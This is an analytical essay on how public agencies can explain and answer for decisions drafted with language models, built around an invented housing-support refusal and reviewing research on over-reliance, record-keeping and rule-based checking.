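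The evidence on giving arguments for and against an answer is mixed. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people science and mathematics problems that were mostly too hard for them. People accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 58.0% when they saw an argument in favour, and 46.9% when they saw arguments on both sides. Those who saw both sides also accepted more right answers than those who saw no explanation. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop in wrong answers accepted between no explanation and both sides is about seven judgements, and the researchers report no significance tests for it.

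In Palta and colleagues' study, seeing arguments on both sides made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without any argument, the average ratings of right and wrong answers were 1.8 points apart on one set of questions and 1.9 on the other. With both arguments, the gaps shrank to 1.0 and 1.5. The questions were easy, so people could already judge the answers well without help. Showing both arguments may therefore suit people who have no idea of the answer but confuse people who already know it. The caseworker probably knows that being in hospital is a good reason to miss an appointment, but she doesn't know that the claimant was there. An argument against refusal would help her mainly by including that fact.

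A plain reminder to verify a model's advice can work as well as a more elaborate method. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes an experiment in which about 400 people answered LSAT and estimation questions before and after seeing a model's advice. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. On the LSAT questions, this group resisted bad advice 56% of the time, compared with 44% without the reminder, and was no less willing to follow good advice. Highlighting the words with the highest model uncertainty raised resistance to 62%, but people also seemed to follow less of the good advice. None of the methods clearly improved final accuracy, and on the estimation questions none improved the balance between following good advice and resisting bad advice. Caseworkers who see the same reminder on every letter would probably soon stop reading it.

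Numerical probabilities are no more dependable. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, people shown the model's probability for each option corrected the most errors on the visual puzzles, though the differences between groups could have been due to chance. On the LSAT questions, people shown probabilities were about as accurate as those shown only the answer. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites two other lab studies in which signs of uncertainty reduced over-reliance or helped people find errors, so showing uncertainty is worth testing on a council's own work. However, a probability for a word such as "without" would not help the caseworker judge whether the refusal was right.

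Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had a simulated AI suggest healthier ingredients for meals. Some people had to decide for themselves first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who received a suggestion with an explanation. A council could easily copy this by having caseworkers note their own provisional view before the tool shows its draft, though that would take up some of the time the tool is supposed to save.

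### Officials with real cases

Most participants in these studies were paid volunteers answering quiz or exam questions. It is hard to find an experiment in which officials used a language model's explanations to judge real cases, so the evidence about public services is indirect.

In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child-welfare agency and used a version of Llama 3.1 to find case notes relevant to the goals that caseworkers had agreed with each family. The model could help show whether a case was progressing, but it failed on cases that called for discretionary judgement based on social work training, the cases where staff would most want help. The study did not test explanations, but whether a claimant had a "good reason" is also a discretionary judgement, so a model's reasons may be least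 reliable on the point that decides the housing case.

Two studies of older systems suggest that officials do not follow software blindly. In 2020 De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania where a fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In 2023 Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reported an experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. Many of them may have been unusually wary, because the experiment ran shortly after a scandal over the Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases.

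Neither system wrote fluent paragraphs, so the results may not apply to language models. The hotline staff also had their own information, including what the caller had told them, but the housing caseworker has read only a summary by the same model that drafted the refusal. She has no other information to check the model's reasons against until she opens the file, and that probably matters more than the wording of the explanation.

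### The person who gets the letter

For a claimant, who doesn't decide whether to accept the model's advice, an explanation could affect how much she trusts the council, whether she thinks the decision is fair, how well she understands it and whether she can challenge it. It could have some of these effects without the others.

Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) had people read about a refused visa application or a suspicion of welfare fraud, each involving an algorithm. Explaining the outcome increased trust more than making the algorithm open to inspection, but the effects differed between the two cases. This suggests that a council would gain little trust by publishing technical documents alone.

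Yurrita and colleagues (2023) studied how 267 people judged the fairness of a decision on an imaginary loan application. Explanations improved their ratings of the information they received, and a chance to contest the decision improved their ratings of the procedure. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either. Telling claimants that an officer has reviewed a decision may therefore reassure them less than councils expect. However, the study used a loan decision rather than a public service, and people can rate a decision as fair when it is wrong.

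People are also poor judges of whether they have understood a model. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them see how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, although a different model had written these afterwards and they had no part in producing the answer. They said yes for only 56.5% of the reasoning the first model had generated before answering.

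The most worrying possibility is that explanations may discourage people from challenging a decision, although the evidence is thin. When Theta gave a wrong answer alone, people said they would ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time, compared with 27.6% when it added an explanation. If claimants reacted the same way, a fuller refusal letter could lead fewer of them to ask about the hospital stay. They might not, because someone who could lose her housing support has far more reason to object than a volunteer answering a quiz. A better test would give people decisions with a known error, vary the explanation, and count how many people name the error in an appeal.

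### What people say they want

Surveys find much demand for openness, but their questions are mostly about AI in general. In *How Do People Feel About AI?* (2025), a survey of about 3,500 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey. These respondents want someone to control the technology, and an explanation of one letter would not give them that. Neither this survey nor the one by Smith and colleagues shows whether a refused claimant would rather have the model's name, the page numbers behind each finding or the telephone number of someone who can review the decision.

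Asking claimants to choose between sample letters would help but would not be enough. In the experiment with meals, people gave their lowest ratings to the designs that best stopped them from accepting wrong advice. A council that chose the most popular letter could be choosing the one least likely to make a claimant notice that her hospital stay is missing.

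## How can an agency answer for an output it cannot fully explain?

If the claimant does notice the omission and complains, the council will have to answer for its refusal. Its lawyer might advise that the model's workings are irrelevant. Public law requires an authority to give the considerations that justify its decision, and a reason can be good even if a model suggested it. A caseworker who checks a draft against the file and the policy, and concludes for herself that refusal is right, can give her reasons truthfully without knowing why the model generated the words "without good reason".

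### Reasons and causes

Courts have long tolerated a similar gap between how a judge reaches a decision and how the judge justifies it. In 1929 the American judge Joseph Hutcheson wrote that he often reached a decision by a hunch and then looked for the law to support it. An appeal court reviews the written opinion, not the hunch.

Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, apply this argument to US regulations. The Act does not forbid agencies from using computational tools. Jones and Ünel think a court is unlikely to examine how an agency used AI if the agency weighs the evidence and responds to the important objections in its published reasons for a rule, unless something else makes the court suspect that the agency relied on AI too much.

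The argument is strongest where the law allows only one answer. If the claimant's savings exceed a fixed limit, the council must refuse, whatever led the model to mention savings. But reasonable officers could disagree about what counts as a good reason for missing an appointment. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that a model can argue soundly for opposite sides of a hard case on different runs. A caseworker who checks only whether each draft is sound might therefore approve a refusal for one person and an offer of support for another in the same position. Both letters would contain good reasons, but chance would have decided who got support. The same check could also miss a bias against disabled claimants. To find either problem, somebody has to investigate what causes the outputs.

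The reasons in a model's draft exist before anyone signs the letter, unlike the late reasons in *Ermakov*. But they reach the caseworker together with a conclusion, and she might only look for facts that fit it. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) quotes the administrative law scholar Bridget Dooling, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking," and warns that review can become a formality even when staff have enough time for it.

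So the lawyer's advice is sound only if the caseworker's check could really have changed the outcome. Her signature is no evidence of that.

### Are officials any easier to explain?

In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues asked whether people hold algorithms to a standard that humans never meet. Nobody can trace a decision through a caseworker's neurons, and people are often wrong about their own motives. In an experiment Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the one on the far right. None mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and almost all denied that it had mattered. Zerilli and colleagues concluded that an algorithm's decisions should be explained the way people explain theirs to one another, in terms of aims and considerations rather than internal structure.

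This is a good answer to anyone who demands an account of all 405 billion parameters. It helps less with the housing letter, because an explanation of the considerations behind an output still has to be true, and models' explanations of their own outputs are often incomplete or misleading.

The philosopher Uwe Peters replied in 2022 that giving reasons changes how people behave. A caseworker who tells a colleague that a hospital stay excuses a missed appointment is under some pressure to treat the next such claimant the same way. Generating the same sentence puts no such pressure on a model, and its next letter may follow a different principle. Günther and Kasirzadeh also argued that some situations justify a higher standard of transparency for algorithms than for people. Scale seems to be a good reason for a higher standard here, because a fault in a popular tool can affect claimants at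 a hundred councils, while one officer's prejudice affects her own cases.

Investigating a model also differs from investigating a person. A court can ask an officer what she read and whether she would have decided another case differently. It can't usefully question a model, but the council can run the same file through the model a hundred times with one fact changed, which nobody can do with an officer. It therefore seems fair to expect such experiments from a council that uses a model, even though nobody expects them from a council that doesn't. They are inexpensive and partly make up for the court's inability to question the model usefully.

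### Keeping a record of the run

The council can run those experiments only if it has kept the records they require. For each letter, it should save the file as the model received it, the caseworker's request, the system prompt, the retrieved documents, the exact model version and settings, the output, and every change people made before sending it. Because identical runs can produce different letters, the council may not be able to recreate an output it did not save.

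Storage is a minor obstacle. At about 2,000 characters a page, the text of the claimant's file takes up 120 kilobytes, so 10,000 such files would need about 1.2 gigabytes. Privacy is harder, because the log is a second copy of people's bank statements and medical letters. The council would have to restrict access to it and delete it along with the case file.

The officers' edits help show whether they are checking the drafts. If officers send most refusals unchanged within two minutes of receiving them, an auditor should doubt that the review is thorough enough to count as a check. Few edits could also mean that the drafts are good, so the council could plant known errors in a few drafts, count how many the officers catch, and stop those letters before they go out.

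Public archives disagree about how much of this an agency must keep. In a memo issued on 21 August 2026, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) says that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether something is a record depends on factors such as whether the agency relied on it in a decision, circulated it or integrated it into its systems. Prompts are likely to be records if an agency saves them in its own system and staff either circulate them or use them for more than personal convenience. Text that stays on a company's platform, such as ChatGPT, is not necessarily a record, because the agency may not have "received" it.

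If the caseworker worked for a federal agency, her summary would probably qualify, because she relied on it to decide a claim. But the agency might not keep it for long, because NARA allows agencies to destroy "intermediary" records, which they use to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. An agency could argue that the summary was only a step towards the refusal letter. That would be hard to reconcile with the memo's statement that records policies must protect the rights of people affected by the government's actions. The memo also suggests that an agency may need to keep the prompts its staff use to search for documents under freedom-of-information law, in case it has to describe the search to a court. A person challenging a refusal of support has at least as good a claim to the prompts behind it.

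Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) object in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions "effectively insulate their decisionmaking from oversight". The memo's definition does seem to create a bad incentive, because an agency that saves less has fewer records to produce.

In NARA's defence, archivists have never wanted to keep every rough note, and the important questions would be hard to find in a log of everything 10,000 employees asked a chatbot. But when something goes wrong, losing the prompt and the retrieved documents is worse than losing rough notes. An investigator can still ask an official what she was thinking after she has thrown away her notes, while asking the model only produces new text.

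Other archives ask for more. Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) says that both inputs and outputs are public records whenever they relate to public business. UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* likewise treats North Carolina officials' prompts as public records. National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* tells agencies to decide according to risk which outputs to keep, along with their prompts, inputs and sources. The Australian approach suits a council best because the council could keep every record behind a refusal of housing support but very little for a newsletter.

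An agency can keep a record without publishing it. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) argues that the public is entitled to know the prompts, the dataset and the programming behind a chatbot's results. A council using a closed model has only the prompts to disclose, and those in case files contain private information. But it could publish its system prompt, since that applies to every case. The US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy does this in *From the Desk of the Chief Counsel* (2025), which presents a set of system prompts for analysing text, with code, for other agencies to adapt. If the council had published its system prompt, somebody might have questioned the instruction to avoid medical detail before it affected a claimant.

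### The dispute over AI in US rulemaking

How much an agency must disclose about its use of a model is now disputed in the United States, where several agencies want AI to help write regulations. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the significant ones, which can number in the thousands. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, proposed using AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations. Ascher and Lewis report in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that DOGE's plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment.

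The Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini. *Don’t Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the campaign group Public Citizen, quotes the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, from a ProPublica investigation: "We don’t even need a very good rule on XYZ." Zerzan thought getting a draft from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. In October 2025, the legal group Student Defense had already sued the Department of Education to make it disclose how far it uses AI in rulemaking. That department appeared to have used AI to review and answer comments.

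Ascher and Lewis argue that the law already requires an explanation. When an agency bases a rule on a mathematical model, courts expect it to explain the model's assumptions and methods and to defend them if challenged. By the same reasoning, an agency that relies on a language model should explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the outputs, and why it considers them reliable. They also think an agency that adopts a model's proposal without scrutiny has abandoned its duty to deliberate, and risks a finding that its stated reasons are contrived.

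Jones and Ünel expect courts to require less, though they warn that a judge who already doubts an agency's reasons may treat its reliance on AI as decisive. They think a decision would be easier to defend if the model set out the advantages and disadvantages of three standards and officials chose one than if the model proposed a single standard and officials adopted it without further explanation. In Newhouse (2026), *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade-union body, similarly warns that opaque AI could bring closer scrutiny from judges.

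The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Ascher and Lewis mainly discuss agencies that barely review the output, while Jones and Ünel have in mind officials who do review it. Jones and Ünel are more convincing about drafting, because a reader can judge an argument in a published rule without knowing who or what first wrote it. Ascher and Lewis are more convincing about summarising, because a reader of the published rule could not tell that a summary had left out an important comment. They cite a US appeals court's warning that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach an official's duty to consider the comments. The council has the same problem, because a reader of the refusal letter cannot tell that the summary omitted the hospital letter.

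Ascher suggests testing the comment summaries on past rulemakings, where staff have already read every comment and know which ones mattered. Officials reviewing an output should also see the prompts, because a leading question such as "Explain why this rule should go" may account for much of the answer.

### Checking the reasons against the rules

If what matters is whether the stated reasons justify the decision, software can help check them without examining the model at all. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a system for doing this and tested it on CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. "Neuro-symbolic" means that it combines a neural network, which handles ordinary language, with a program that applies strict logic. It works as follows:

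1. A language model, OpenAI's o1, translates the CalFresh regulations into logical rules, each with a reference to its source.
2. The same model translates the county's stated reason into the same vocabulary, and other software extracts the facts of the case from the record of an appeal hearing.
3. A program called a solver checks whether the rules, the facts, the reason and the outcome can all be true together.
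4. If they can't, the solver returns a small group of rules that contribute to the contradiction.

In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his gross income was too high for a household of one. The relevant rule is

$$\text{GrossIncome} > \text{Limit}(\text{HouseholdSize}) \;\Rightarrow\; \neg\,\text{Eligible}$$

where ¬ means "not". The man earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082. The solver found no contradiction. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" and left the reason as it was, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the income rule.

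The test used 50 cases, ten for each of five kinds of condition. The solver gave the right result for both versions of every case on income, residency, citizenship and resources, and was right 90% of the time on student status. It was less accurate at identifying which rules were responsible. On a measure that penalises both missing and irrelevant rules, where 1 is perfect, it scored from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

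These results are weaker evidence than they look. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla write that their method reveals violations even when an explanation seems reasonable to human readers. But the faulty explanations in the test were real ones with the outcome reversed, in effect "your income is too high, so you qualify", and any reader would notice that. A better test would check whether the solver finds the faults that hearing judges found in notices they rejected.

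The housing case shows what such a system could catch. Suppose the council adopted the rule that being in hospital on a date d is a good reason for missing an appointment on that date:

$$\text{InHospital}(d) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{GoodReason}(d)$$

If the facts included the claimant's hospital stay, the statement that she had no good reason would contradict the rule, and the solver would stop the letter. If the facts came from the model's summary, which left out the stay, the solver would find no contradiction. The check is therefore useful only if somebody separately extracts the facts from the full file.

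Somebody also has to write the rule, and no list could cover everything that counts as "good reason". Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla accept that logical rules cannot fully capture discretion or loosely worded legal standards. Their method suits income limits and deadlines much better. It tests only the reasons given, so it works whether a language model, an older program or an official wrote the letter.

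### Letting explicit rules decide

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further, arguing that public bodies should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. In a 2019 article, she argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would make the original model unnecessary. If explanations are wrong in one case in ten, a person affected by a decision can't tell whether the explanation they were given is correct.

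Rudin also denied that interpretable models have to be less accurate. In one example, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS may draw on more than 130 factors. Rudin proposed that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model when an interpretable one performs equally well.

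This is hard to apply to language models mainly because of the condition about equal performance. Rudin's strongest evidence comes from tabular data, where each column already has a clear meaning. Nobody has a short list of rules that can summarise a sixty-page file or draft a letter.

The philosopher Alex John London objected more broadly the same year that reliable results can matter more than explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where trials can show whether patients recover, but there is no comparable trial to show whether a claimant had a good reason to miss an appointment. Interpretable models also don't guarantee better oversight. In experiments that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, people who could see how a simple model calculated the prices of flats were worse at noticing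 its large mistakes, perhaps because the extra detail distracted them.

A council can still apply much of Rudin's argument if it uses the model to propose facts from the file and explicit rules to decide what follows from them. People have been writing laws as programs since at least 1986, when Sergot and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act in computer logic.

In the invented points scheme, the model would fill in a form with the claimant's rent, savings, children and missed appointments, with a page number and an exact quotation for each entry. Ordinary software could confirm that the quoted words appear on that page. The caseworker would approve or correct each entry, and a program would add up the points. If the model overlooked the hospital letter, the form would read "Reason for missing first appointment: none found". The caseworker could check this much more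 easily than a paragraph about the claimant's attitude. Once the caseworker entered the hospital stay, the claimant would reach 40 points and qualify.

The model could then draft a letter from the approved form. Because it would only have to word the outcome and reasons it was given, the caseworker could check the one-page letter against the one-page form. Nobody would need to know why the model chose a particular phrase, provided it had added no new reason.

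This design also has weaknesses. Checking quotations catches invented evidence but not evidence the model missed. Under English law, an authority with discretion generally can't apply a policy so rigidly that it ignores exceptional cases, so someone must be able to depart from the points. A simple, explicit rule can also be unlawful, as Robodebt showed.

### Leaving the model out

For some tasks, checking an output takes as long as doing the work without a model. Ascher argues that agencies should not use a model for them. A lawyer can check whether a proposed rule fits one court decision, but checking a model's claim that it fits every relevant decision means doing the research again. Skerry thinks checking takes this long in rulemaking generally, because reviewers would have to look for missing evidence as well as false statements. Public Citizen therefore opposes all use of AI in rulemaking,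 although its memo also recommends safeguards because agencies are already using AI.

On this test, the council should not rely on a summary when deciding to refuse support. An officer can be sure that a summary has left out nothing important only by reading the file, and after that she hardly needs the summary. The model could still help afterwards by searching for evidence she overlooked.

The council could use the tool more freely for decisions in the claimant's favour. If a summary leads an officer to grant support by mistake, the council loses money, whereas a mistaken refusal could leave the claimant homeless. The council could let officers approve clear cases with the tool's help but require a person to read the whole file before any refusal. Approvals would still need spot checks, because faster decisions for people with simple files could leave people with complicated ones waiting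 longer.

A council should also not let a language model decide a claim alone where the law entitles people to an account of the procedure "actually applied" to their data. Repeated testing can show which facts affected the output, but it is uncertain whether that would satisfy a court, and claimants should not have to bring a lawsuit to settle the question.

Leaving the model out can harm claimants by delaying decisions. If a council has a six-month backlog, a claimant facing eviction may be worse off with a fully explained decision in September than with a partly explained one in March. This is a good argument for using the model to sort post, find documents and speed up approvals, but not for using an unread summary to support a refusal.

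### The claimant's file

Suppose the council kept a full record of the run in March, and the claimant asks for a review in June. An officer who took no part in the original decision reads all sixty pages and finds the hospital letter on page 52. The council writes to her:

> On 3 March we refused you housing support because you missed appointments on 12 January and 9 February. That decision was wrong, and we withdraw it. A letter from the hospital (page 52 of your file) shows that you were a patient there from 10 to 14 January, which was a good reason for missing the first appointment. We found no explanation for the second, but section 4 of our policy lets us refuse support only if someone misses two appointments without good reason. You meet all the other conditions, so you will receive support, backdated to 3 March. In March, an officer used an AI model to summarise your file and draft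 our refusal. The summary left out the hospital's letter, which the officer did not open. Our tests show that this very probably happened because we had instructed the model to avoid medical detail. The officer who reviewed your case read your whole file and did not use the model. If you disagree with any part of this decision, you can call the reviewing officer on the number above.

The letter addresses the claimant's original questions, and she can check almost all of it herself. A court or an auditor would also need the rest of the file. The case is invented, as are the entries below.

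| Part of the file | Contents | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's review in March | Log showing that she opened pages 1 to 3 and page 41, and sent the letter eight minutes after receiving the draft | What she thought about the missed appointments, if anything |
| Input | All sixty pages, her request, the system prompt with the name of the person who last changed it, and the housing policy the tool retrieved | Whether the supplier or developer added other text |
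| Model and settings | Exact version, system fingerprint and temperature | Most of what the developer used to train it |
| Output and edits | Summary, draft, the one sentence she changed, and the letter as sent | The full chain of thought, which the developer withheld |
| Tests of the omission | The hospital letter was missing from 97 of 100 repeated summaries, and from 4 of 100 without the instruction to avoid medical detail | How the instruction changed the model's computation |
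| Tests of the ground for refusal | 70 of 100 drafts cited missed appointments, and 15 of 100 after staff added the hospital stay to the appointment notes | Why those 15 still cited them |
| Tests on other cases | Omissions of medical evidence in 300 closed cases, with separate figures for disabled claimants | Whether the results hold for unusual files or the next version of the model |

A court reviewing the March decision would not need most of this. The log and the letter show that the officer refused support without considering the hospital stay, and the court would probably set the decision aside for that reason alone. It could not tell from the file whether she would still have refused if she had read page 52.

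The auditor could go further and estimate how likely it is that the instruction caused the omission in the claimant's own summary. If the original run was typical of the 100 repeated ones, the probability is at least

$$\frac{0.97 - 0.04}{0.97} \approx 0.96$$

because at most 4 of the 97 omissions would have happened without the instruction. The figure is approximate, since it comes from only 200 runs, and it assumes that the service still runs the same model in the same way. It is still strong evidence about a single output, and it tells the council what to change and which old cases to reopen.

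The phrase "without good reason" almost certainly came from section 4 of the policy that the tool retrieved. When staff replaced it there with "without acceptable cause", most of the drafts that cited missed appointments used the new wording. But the policy only describes when the council may refuse support, and the file does not show why the model applied the phrase to a claimant whose reason was on page 52.
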